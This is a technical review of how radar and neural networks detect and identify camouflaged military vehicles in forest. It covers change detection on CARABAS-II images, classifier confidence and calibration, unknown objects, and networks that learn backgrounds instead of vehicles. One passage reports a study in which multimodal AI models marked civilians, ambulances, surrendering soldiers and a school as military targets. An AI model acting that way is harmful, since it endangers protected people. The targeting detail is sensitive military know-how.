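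Ulander, Lundberg and colleagues (2005), in *Change detection for low-frequency SAR ground surveillance*, found 10 to 100 times as many false alarms without an earlier image for comparison, at the same probability of detection. Applied to the baseline's 0.67, that gives roughly 7 to 70 per square kilometre. They also found that tests using the phase of the echoes did slightly better at full resolution than tests using only their strength, but worse after averaging neighbouring cells.

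### Denser forest and other radars

The pines at Vidsel were sparse, and Lundberg and colleagues warn that vehicles are harder to separate from clutter in old, dense forest. In *Circular-Aperture VHF-Band Synthetic Aperture Radar for Detection of Vehicles in Forest Concealment*, Frolind, Gustavsson and colleagues (2012) tested CARABAS-II in dense forest, on ordinary straight flights and on full circles. Flying a full circle lets the radar view each vehicle from every side and sharpens the resolution to about one square metre.

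| Method in dense forest | False alarms per km² | Detection, straight flight | Detection, circular flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 30 | 40% | 80% |
| Change detection | 2 | 70% | 90% |

Circling doubled the detection rate for single images, but it requires more complex processing and more accurate knowledge of the flight path. On straight flights over dense forest, change detection found only 70% of the vehicles, compared with 97% at Vidsel, while allowing three times as many false alarms as the Vidsel baseline. The two experiments may have differed in ways other than the forest, but a user searching dense forest should expect a detection rate closer to 70%.

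In *Change detection of vehicle-sized targets in forest concealment*, Ulander, Flood and colleagues (2011) compared CARABAS-II with LORA, a second Swedish radar that works at 225 to 470 megahertz. They hid 21 targets of five types in forest and flew both radars over them from several directions. CARABAS-II performed better on these targets, which is consistent with its longer wavelengths.

Performance fell as the radar viewed the ground more obliquely, mainly because the targets returned less power. The best detector at one viewing angle wasn't always the best at another. All 24 public images have the same viewing angle, 58 degrees from the vertical at the centre, so they can't show which detector would work best at other angles.

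### Twenty years of better scores

Researchers have reanalysed the public images many times, mostly by describing the clutter better or by using more than two images.

Molin, Fabrin and colleagues subtracted one radar image from another in *Iterative Change Detection Algorithm for Low-Frequency UWB SAR* (2016). Their program removes every pixel more than six standard deviations from the average, recalculates the average and spread, and repeats until it finds no more. Recalculating helps because bright vehicles inflate the spread, which hides weaker ones. A likelihood ratio test in *Incoherent detection of man-made objects obscured by foliage in forest area* (2017) detected up to 96% of targets with far fewer than one false alarm per square kilometre.

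Palm, Alves and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack*, replaced the single earlier image with a stack of eight. For every pixel they took the median, the middle value of the eight. Each layout of vehicles appears in only two of the images, so the median shows the forest without them. This method kept the baseline's 579 detections and cut the false alarms from 96 to 22. Palm and colleagues attribute ten of the 22 to faults in the radar system and the image processing and argue that these aren't really false alarms, but they could still send soldiers to search empty forest. Some of the eight images were taken after the one being searched. An army searching a new image would have no later ones, so it would need several earlier flights on the same heading.

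Mittmann Voigt, Irion Alves and colleagues (2023), in *A Statistical Analysis for Intensity Wavelength-Resolution SAR Difference Images*, subtracted a third image from both images of each pair. Pedro, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Change Detection based on Bayes’ Theorem for Intensity Wavelength-Resolution SAR Difference Images*, combined a similar subtraction with a different model of the clutter. Their reported detection rate is the highest in the table below.

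| Analysis of the 24 images | Vehicles detected | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and colleagues (baseline) | 97% | 0.67 |
| Molin and colleagues | 95.5% | 0.21 |
| Palm and colleagues | 97% | 0.15 |
| Mittmann Voigt and colleagues, low threshold | 98% | 1.45 |
| Mittmann Voigt and colleagues, high threshold | 95% | 0.15 |
| Pedro and colleagues, high threshold | 97.67% | 0.25 |
| Pedro and colleagues, low threshold | 98.94% | 1.00 |

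At about 97% detection, false alarms fell from 0.67 to 0.15 per square kilometre, a substantial gain on these images. The differences between the highest detection rates are too small to mean much. Pedro and colleagues report 98.94%, compared with 98.72% and 98.58% for two older clutter models, a gap of one or two vehicles in 600. They chose a key setting for each model by its performance on the same 24 images. They also acknowledge that their counting method can merge two neighbouring reports into one, which can change the number of vehicles found.

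The image on which the baseline did poorly has stayed difficult. Palm and colleagues found only 15 of its 25 vehicles. In the low-threshold analysis by Mittmann Voigt and colleagues, 92 of the 209 false alarms came from this image.

### What the scores don't cover

The 600 vehicles are 25 vehicles parked in four layouts and imaged by radar six times in each layout. The 144 square kilometres searched are the same 6 square kilometres imaged 24 times. The repeated images show how much results vary from flight to flight, but they provide little evidence about results in another forest, and far less than 600 separately hidden vehicles would. All the images come from one campaign in early summer, so they also don't show how well an image taken in July cancels one taken in January.

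The layouts were easy for the detector. Molin and colleagues and Palm and colleagues both write that the experimenters spaced the vehicles evenly to make them easier to identify. The vehicles stood about 50 metres apart, all facing the same way within each layout. The baseline's CFAR frame reaches only about 15 metres from the pixel under test, so no vehicle raised the threshold for its neighbour. Trucks parked side by side under the thickest trees would be harder to detect.

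The most serious gap is that Palm and colleagues expected only the target vehicles to change between images. That is reasonable on a closed military range, but many other things change in a working forest. Change detection reports any large metal object that has arrived since the earlier image, regardless of who owns it. The smallest vehicles at Vidsel were about as long as a family car, so length alone would not distinguish the two.

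In the ten-square-kilometre wood with five military vehicles, a rate of 0.15 false alarms per square kilometre means one or two in total. If the forestry machine and the family car arrived after the earlier image was taken, they could add two more. That would more than double the false alarm rate, even though the detector was working as designed. A busier forest, with loggers, campers or refugees, would have more of these civilian vehicles.

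Change detection can also miss a tank that was already under the trees when the earlier image was taken, because it removes objects that appear in both images, such as fences. An operator can look for the tank in the new image alone, but then the trunks and power lines are no longer removed.

### What learned detectors have added

The detectors described so far use formulas that people chose. A learned detector instead learns from labelled examples how to separate vehicles from clutter. El-Darymli and colleagues explain that an ordinary CFAR detector uses only brightness, and that uneven clutter or many targets close together can overwhelm it. A learned detector might do better because it could also use a blob's size, its shape and the pattern around it.

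*Detection of Camouflaged Vehicles for VHF-band SAR Based on Regression Models* (Machado, 2019) applied logistic regression to the CARABAS-II images, mainly to reduce false alarms with little computation. This method learns a weight for each measurement and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Mittmann Voigt and colleagues cite two papers from 2022 that apply neural networks to long-wave radar images, one to remove false alarms from change detection and the other to find changes in stacks of images. Both networks build on change detection rather than replacing it. Masarik and colleagues' network likewise only filtered the output of a simpler detector.

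The public images leave little room to show that learned detectors are better. At one false alarm per square kilometre, Pedro and colleagues miss about six of the 600 vehicles, so a perfect network could find only about six more. A truck that covers a few cells also has hardly any shape to learn. That leaves its brightness and its recent arrival, and the older detectors already use both.

Testing such a network fairly is also difficult with images from only one site. If researchers train it on some of the images and test it on the others, the same trees, fences and power lines appear in both sets. A good score could then come partly from features the network has learned about that site, and researchers would need to test it on images of a different forest to find out.

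Learning could help most with civilian vehicles, if the radar's resolution is good enough to tell them apart from military ones. The network would need labelled examples of forestry machines and cars under trees. The published positions cover only the 25 military vehicles, so a network trained on these images has no examples showing that a newly arrived forestry machine isn't a target.

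## How a neural network names an object and scores its confidence

After a detector marks a place in an image, a classifier names what is there. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which calculate an answer from the image using many adjustable numbers called weights. A standard network returns a name and a confidence for any image, even if the object is unlike anything in its training data.

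### From pixels to a name

The software first cuts out a small square of the image around the detected location. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher used radar squares of 128 by 128 pixels, each centred on one of ten types of military vehicle.

The software next adjusts the brightness. The strongest pixels in a radar image can be tens of thousands of times brighter than the weakest, so a few of them can dominate the result. Kreucher found that networks did poorly when the software only rescaled the values and better when it reduced the extremes. One of the better methods kept only the 400 brightest of the 16,384 pixels and rounded their values to six levels. In a forest, some of the brightest pixels could come from a tree trunk, so this method might keep those and discard part of the truck.

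The first layer of the network then slides small filters across the square. A filter is a grid of weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the results. If a three-by-three filter has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, the sum is 0 on a patch of even brightness. If the left column lies on dark pixels of 0.1 and the right column on bright pixels of 0.9, the sum is 2.4, so this filter responds to vertical edges.

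The second layer applies filters to the output of the first and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers can respond to larger parts, such as a wheel or a turret. In a detailed radar image, the features available to the network are mostly bright points. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) attributes these points to strong reflections from corners and flat plates.

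The last layer produces one score, z, for each class on the network's list. The softmax formula turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Here k is the number of classes. The network reports the class with the highest p and usually gives that p as its confidence. The table applies the formula to invented scores for three classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier and truck.

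| Object in the image | Tank score | Carrier score | Truck score | Name and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 5 | 3 | 2 | Tank, 84% |
| Same tank, gun and turret hidden | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | Carrier, 51% |
| Forestry machine | −5 | −7 | −8 | Tank, 84% |

The weights come from training on labelled images. For each image, the training program calculates a loss of −ln p, where p is the network's figure for the correct class. For the tank in the open, the loss is 0.17. If the object were a truck, the loss would be 3.17, because the network gave "truck" only 4%. The program changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with other images many thousands of times. The loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, even after the network names every training image correctly, so further training can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

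Training programs also alter the images so that the network depends less on accidental details. Kreucher's program moves the vehicle off-centre by up to 10% of the image and adds random clutter. Neither change simulates a tree hiding half the vehicle.

When leaves hide part of a tank, the network has fewer parts to match, and those left may fit several classes. In the table, the gun and turret account for 2.5 of the tank's 5 points. Without them, the tracks and flat metal sides fit a carrier slightly better than a tank. A real network doesn't add up parts this neatly, but it has the same difficulty. Training on partly hidden examples helps, as the Linz group found with people in woods, but a training set contains only some of the many ways a tree can hide a vehicle.

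### A closed list of names

The forestry machine in the table fits all three classes badly, but the network labels it a tank with 84% confidence, the same as for the real tank. Softmax uses only the differences between the scores, which are identical in the two cases. It also divides 100% among the listed classes, which do not include "none of these".

Real class lists are short too. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) lists the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, the usual test set for radar classifiers, which include tanks, armoured carriers, a military truck and a bulldozer. A network trained only on these has no class for a tractor. It might label a tractor as a bulldozer, which would be fairly harmless, or as a tank, which would be a more serious mistake.

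Scores on MSTAR have been close to perfect for years. The network in *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) named 2,409 of 2,420 test images correctly, or 99.55%. But all of those images showed vehicles from the list. If a detector passed such a network the five military vehicles, the forestry machine and the family car from the ten-square-kilometre wood, the network would probably give the last two military names. Its accuracy would then be 71%, even if it named all five military vehicles correctly.

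The standard test is easy in other ways. For eight of the ten types, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's inventory of the images lists only one vehicle, which appears in both the training and the test images. The radar pointed down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. A high score therefore shows mainly that the network can recognise the same vehicle from almost the same angle, and part of the score may come from the ground around the vehicle.

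Researchers have devised harder versions of the test, with viewing angles of 30 and 45 degrees, coarser images, or an artificial patch over part of the vehicle. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count more than 33 such variants, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The common variants hide at most 50% of the vehicle and use a resolution no coarser than 0.7 metres. But the summer wood in the earlier example would hide about 86% of a truck from a camera above it, and a long-wave radar may have a resolution of only 2 metres.

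### Naming vehicles under trees

Few researchers have tried to classify vehicles in radar images taken through foliage. In *Automatic target recognition in low resolution foliage penetrating SAR* (2021), Vint, Anderson and colleagues did so by applying neural networks to real images. They had few images, so they enlarged the training set with a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of networks trained against each other, in which one produces artificial images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. They then added a decision step based on ROC curves to reduce errors and measure how far a user could rely on the classifier's output.

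The decision step is the more promising part because it checks the network's answer before anyone uses it. The artificial images are of limited help. They can vary what the real images contain, but they can't add a vehicle type that the radar never recorded, or any forest besides the one in the real images.

Coarse resolution also limits what any network can identify in such images. In the public CARABAS-II images, a network could probably separate the small terrain vehicles from the trucks by size. But the two types of truck differ in length by only a metre, which is less than half a resolution cell, and civilian trucks come in the same lengths. The later layers have only a blob and its surroundings to work with, because details such as wheels and turrets are not visible.

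Ordinary photographs contain far more detail, but camouflage reduces the contrast that the first layer depends on. If a vehicle and the ground behind it both have a brightness of 0.5, the edge filter returns 0, as it would for bare ground. The network must then rely on weaker evidence, such as a change of texture or a shadow in the wrong place.

Public research on this problem mostly uses pictures of camouflaged animals, and it usually measures how closely the software's outline matches the true one. A good score shows that the software can separate a moth from bark, but not whether it would label a truck under a net as a truck, a tank or a pile of logs. The Linz group's drone-swarm tests are closer to the military problem, though the car in them wasn't camouflaged. The classifier in those tests had very low confidence when branches covered part of the car. High confidence in a wrong answer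 is more dangerous, because low confidence at least serves as a warning.

### Confidence and accuracy

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

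ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose a network gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 22 (55%) right. The first bin has a gap of 15 percentage points and the second a gap of 5, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

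A low ECE doesn't make a network accurate. A network that gave every answer 25% confidence and was right a quarter of the time would have an ECE of zero. The measure also applies only to the kind of images in the test, so a network can have a low ECE on images of open fields and a high one on images of woods.

The best-known military example of such a failure comes from the US Air Force. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Simpson said an experimental program had done well with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It did poorly when testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

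Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. If every answer had that confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be 65 percentage points. He blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on the technology.

This is an official's remark, not a published test. Simpson's account omits the number of images and how the testers counted a correct answer, and it has no mention of trees. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the account which change caused the failure. But this kind of failure is plausible, and later experiments with public data have measured milder versions of it.

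*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a network on pictures of digits from two collections and tested it on pictures from a third. The calibration error rose from 1.54% to 16.2%, although the network was still recognizing the digits 0 to 9. Moving from an open field to a forest changes an image at least as much, though the calibration error there could be quite different.

### Recalibration

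The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number T before applying softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy on a separate set of labelled images. With T = 2, the confidence for the tank in the open falls from 84% to 63%.

The forestry machine's confidence also falls from 84% to 63%, because T changes both sets of scores in the same way. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so the network still labels the machine a tank. In the Air Force case, a suitable T could have lowered the average confidence to 25%. That would have been a useful warning to the operator, but the program would have been no better at finding missiles.

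The engineers also need labelled images from the new conditions to choose a suitable T. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling often fails after even a moderate change in the data. It also says that research on these models has almost ignored calibration, and describes itself as the first systematic assessment of how well they stay calibrated when conditions change. Anyone buying such a model before 2026 therefore had little evidence on whether its confidence scores would remain reliable in a new region.

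Other methods try to train the network to be less overconfident without using data from the new conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) argues that methods requiring such data have limited practical use when the changes are varied and unknown in advance. Its method filters fine detail out of the training images, on the theory that a change of conditions mainly alters fine patterns. This could help with a different camera or a noisier picture, but it is less likely to help under trees, where branches also hide large parts of the vehicle and break up its outline.

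### Why a higher threshold may not help

An operator who distrusts a network can set it to report only the answers with the highest confidence scores. This works if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The table shows two hypothetical networks, each with 25 right and 75 wrong answers. Right answers tend to score higher in network A, while right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores in network B.

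| Confidence required | A: right / wrong | A: share right | B: right / wrong | B: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 75 | 25% | 25 / 75 | 25% |
| 80% | 20 / 30 | 40% | 15 / 45 | 25% |
| 95% | 12 / 5 | 71% | 5 / 15 | 25% |

Raising the threshold for network B removes the same proportion of right and wrong answers, so the operator receives fewer reports, but each is as likely to be wrong as before. Simpson's remarks don't show whether the Air Force program was more like A or B, because either network could have an average confidence of 90%.

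The same problem arises with objects that aren't on the list. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that some images get high confidence even though they belong to no known class. The forestry machine in the earlier table is a simple example. According to the survey, engineers have commonly set a threshold on the assumption that unknown objects would get a low probability.

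Researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well a score separates known from unknown objects. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50% is no better than guessing. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested four kinds of score on ordinary images with three existing networks. The table gives its results for two of the networks.

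| Score | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 60% | 84% |
| Energy | 65% | 87% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53% | 88% |

ResNet-50 is an older image classifier, and CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. The energy score is based on ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)], which keeps the overall size of the scores z₁ to zₖ that softmax discards. In the invented example, it gives 5.2 for the tank in the open and −4.8 for the forestry machine, although softmax treats the two alike. In the experiment, it improved on softmax by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The last two scores measure how far an image lies from the training examples in the network's internal description of it. With ResNet-50 they performed close to chance, which suggests that the choice of network matters more than the choice of score.

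Even with the better figures, many errors remain. When the threshold is set to classify 95% of one group correctly, ResNet-50's softmax score misclassifies 87% of the other group, compared with 40% for CLIP. An operator using a score like ResNet-50's in a forest would have to accept most of the tractors or reject most of the tanks.

### What declining to answer costs

A network with a threshold for unfamiliar objects can leave them unnamed, which solves the closed-list problem in principle. In practice, any threshold will still let the network name some unknown objects and reject some known ones. Rejecting known objects may be especially common under foliage, because a tank seen through branches looks unlike the unobstructed tanks in most training sets. A network that rejects unfamiliar images could therefore reject the vehicles that the army bought it to find.

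Researchers disagree about how to score this trade-off. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) uses operational open-set accuracy, which fixes the threshold on one set of images and then counts, on another set, the known objects that the network names correctly and the unknown ones that it rejects. *SmoothOperator* (2026), which deals with classes that look alike, argues against using this measure because a threshold chosen this way has no direct connection to the real boundary between known and unknown classes in the new setting.

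The objection is sound, but armies also have to choose a threshold before a mission, using the images they have, so a test with the same constraint is more realistic than one that averages over every possible threshold. Another weakness is that the measure gives every test image equal weight, so the score depends on the mix of known and unknown objects. With 90 known objects and 10 unknown ones, a network that names 95% of the known objects correctly and never declines to name an object would score 85.5%. With 10 known and 90 unknown, a mix closer to that in a forest full of loggers' vehicles, the same network would score 9.5%.

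*SmoothOperator* instead reports how many known objects a network names correctly when it wrongly accepts 5% of the unknown ones. This measure is easier to apply to a search. If 100 unfamiliar civilian vehicles were in the area, the network would give about five of them a military name, provided they were as easy to reject as the unknown objects in the test.

Declining to name an object also helps only if there is a useful follow-up. A drone could fly closer or look from another angle, or a person could examine the image. If the system drops the object instead, the operator may see nothing on the screen and conclude that nothing is hidden in the wood.

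### Models without a fixed list

General-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text don't need a fixed list of vehicles, and can recognise a tractor, a school or an ambulance. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) asked these models to mark military targets in drone and satellite images. In the drone scenes, most of which were computer-generated, the models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

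Many models marked a primary school beside a military complex as a target in real satellite images of Minab, Iran. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Vals AI didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, so these figures aren't error rates for a weapon. They also don't show whether a model failed to recognise the school or recognised it and marked it anyway.

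## Whether the network has learned the vehicle or its surroundings

In the best-known cautionary tale about neural networks, the US Army wants software that finds camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers take 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 of woods without, and train a network on half of them. It labels the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than guessing. The researchers took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The weather is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object.

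The story probably isn't true. Gwern collected many versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on almost every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had learned to recognize the clouds, the time of day or the processing of the film. None has been traced to a report of an actual experiment. One of the earliest printed versions is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the article calls the story a "legend", while a 1992 book by Hubert Dreyfus repeats it almost word for word without calling it one.

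The story probably began with a question from the audience at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He had said at the talk that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, though he didn't claim in the email that anyone had checked.

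Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Kanal and Randall, who were building a simple network at Philco-Ford to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their processing removed the overall brightness of the photographs, so Fredkin's explanation was probably wrong, at least for the version they published. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Gwern suggests that the classification kept the two from publishing further papers, which might have ended the rumour.

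Gwern accepts that shortcuts are real but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Programmers now routinely even out the brightness of training images, shift and recolour them at random, and start from a network that has already learned from a million varied photographs. They can also map which pixels influenced an answer, which would soon show if a network was ignoring the tank. Recognition software usually gets worse on a new collection of pictures without becoming useless. In a 2011 comparison that Gwern cites, a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57% to 36%.

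One of the real cases on Gwern's list closely resembles a problem in military radar. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in vials of alcohol, one box at a time, with a single kind in each box. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the network learned to identify the insects from the bubbles.

### Grass that gives away the tank

MSTAR is a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, released in the late 1990s by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA. Classifiers now score about 99% on it. Each image shows a vehicle in the middle of a patch of flat grassland, so a network could learn to rely on the grass instead of the vehicle.

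Warnings about this score go back more than twenty years, as Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods did well by using the clutter around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. They warned against assuming that results on MSTAR would hold in real conditions. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone, and it was right over 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

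Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, took a network that scored 98% on MSTAR and blacked out parts of the test images. The score fell to 27% when they hid the vehicle and to 33% when they hid the clutter. The results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the ZSU, an anti-aircraft gun, in 99% of its images from the vehicle alone, but the BTR-70, an armoured carrier, in only 6%. It recognised the BTR-70 in 70% of its images from the clutter alone.

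Blacked-out images are unlike anything in the training data, so the black areas may have caused part of the fall in accuracy. The network correctly labelled 97% of the ZIL truck images that showed only clutter, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may answer "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain.

How can grass identify a vehicle? Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, compared the brightness of each vehicle with that of the ground around it. They used the signal-to-clutter ratio, in decibels:

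SCR = 20 log₁₀(average target brightness / average clutter brightness)

If a vehicle is four times as bright as the grass, the ratio of their brightness is about 12 decibels. In MSTAR this ratio differs from one vehicle type to another, but for each type it is similar in the training and test images. All the scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of the plants affect the echo. If one tank stood on wetter grass than the others, a network could use the brightness of the grass to identify it in both sets of images.

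They also used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the score for the correct vehicle. The program starts with an image of faint noise, adds the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when each part is added. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

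Li and colleagues then randomly rescaled the clutter so that the brightness ratio no longer differed between vehicle types. The clutter's share fell, which supports their explanation, but the larger networks still used the grass's texture. Evening out the brightness of the whole image, one of the safeguards Gwern mentions, wouldn't remove either clue, because it changes the vehicle and the grass together.

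### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Shaya repeated this kind of test with a newer network and a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, mostly cars, vans, buses and trucks, in five scenes and from four viewing angles. Its creators wanted more variety than MSTAR, which they criticised for its single grass field.

Shaya trained separate copies of the network ConvNeXt-Small on three kinds of input: the whole image, the image with a black square over the vehicle, and the image with everything outside that square black. Each copy had the same masking in training and testing, which avoids a problem in the test by Belloni and colleagues, where the black areas were unfamiliar to the network. The table gives averages over three runs. For the last two columns, the networks trained on only two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The new scenes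 were a factory, an urban area and woodland.

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed | Two training scenes | Three new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles when the black square hiding the vehicle was 96 pixels wide, which left only a narrow frame of grass in the 128-pixel-wide image. Accuracy was nearly the same, 74.9%, with a 64-pixel square, so the clue is spread across the grass and isn't just next to the vehicle. On ATRNet-STAR, accuracy from the background alone was 63.3%, 25 times the score for guessing. The position of the black square explains little of this, because a network given only the position scored 5.2%.

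The 63.3% may partly reflect the random division of ATRNet-STAR's images between training and testing. Images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so the network could have matched patches of ground to ones in its training images.

A high background-only score shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle. A network trained on whole images might still make little use of the background, since the vehicle alone gives almost as high a score. Finding out whether it does requires testing the network on images from a different location.

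### What happens in a new scene

Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8% in the new scenes. Hiding the background raised it to 30.8%, with gains in all three scenes, so the background had been making the network less accurate.

However, hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The training data may explain part of the remaining loss. For 29 of the 40 vehicle types, all the training images came from the sandstone scene, so the network had little variety from which to learn their shapes. The vehicle-only images also still contained a lot of ground, because the square around the vehicle was 80 pixels wide, while the median vehicle fits in a 45-by-45 box, less than a third of the square's area. A tighter square might have recovered more, but Shaya reports only this size for the new scenes.

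The failure is milder than the one in the tank story, since 22.8% is nine times the accuracy of guessing. But it is hard to reconcile with Gwern's view that such problems are neither particularly serious nor common in practice. ConvNeXt had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and Shaya had adjusted the contrast of the radar images and randomly flipped and shifted them. These are much the same safeguards that Gwern expects to help. Testing on held-out images from the training scenes did not reveal the problem, because the network identified 96.8% of them correctly.

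SARATR-X learned from radar images from the start. Its developers hid parts of about 180,000 images and trained it to fill them in. Despite this training, it got more information from the background than ConvNeXt did in Shaya's tests. It matched ConvNeXt on whole images from MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, but scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was removed. In the new scenes it scored only 16.8%, or 26.1% with the background hidden.

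Shaya suspects that learning to fill in missing parts of an image teaches a network a lot about terrain texture, but hasn't tested this. In the official ATRNet-STAR results, SARATR-X scores slightly higher than ConvNeXt in new scenes (19.5% versus 16.5%), so the ranking of the two depends on how they are trained. All of these scores are too low for a system that identifies targets.

### Viewing angles and incomplete libraries

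A vehicle's radar image also changes with the depression angle δ, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length h / tan δ. The echo from the vehicle's top arrives earlier than the echo from the ground below it, so the top appears shifted towards the radar by h × tan δ in the image. The table applies both formulas to a truck 3 metres high.

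| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Shift of the top |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 11.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 30° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |

Shaya trained networks on images from one, two or three of these angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type, and tested them at the remaining angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

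Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. With a gap of 15 degrees between training and test angles, accuracy was 58% with one training angle and 56% with three. Images from distant angles could even lower accuracy by replacing more useful ones. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71% accuracy, but training at both 15 and 30 degrees gave 64%.

The steepest view was the hardest, and no network scored above 42% at 60 degrees unless it had trained at that angle. The shift of the vehicle's top fits this result better than the change in its shadow, because between 45 and 60 degrees the top moves by 2.2 metres while the shadow shortens by only 1.3. Shaya didn't test the cause, and other reflections from the vehicle also change with the angle. The Air Force's missile-finding program also failed after a change of viewing angle, but its sensor changed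 at the same time.

Armies are likely to have gaps of this kind in their reference libraries, the labelled images a network learns from. They can take radar images of their own trucks from every angle, but may have only a few images of an enemy's. Shaya simulated this by training the network on 30 vehicle types at two angles and the other 10 at only one, then testing it at the second angle.

With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no images of any type at the test angle. Adding images of the 30 types had therefore reduced accuracy on the other 10. The network labelled 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of the 30. Shaya explains that the look of the angle had become a shortcut. Every training image at the test angle showed one of the 30 types, so the network tended to assign one of those labels. It also labelled 69%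 of the images of the 30 types correctly, so a user could easily conclude that it worked well at this angle. With a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy on the missing types fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the experiments counted only which vehicles the software named, not how confident it was. The proposed remedy is to send an image to an analyst when the library has no images of a candidate vehicle from near the same viewing angle. The software would have to check every vehicle that might be in the area. If it checked only the one it had named, it would usually find plenty of images at the right angle and raise no warning.

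### What carries over to vehicles under trees

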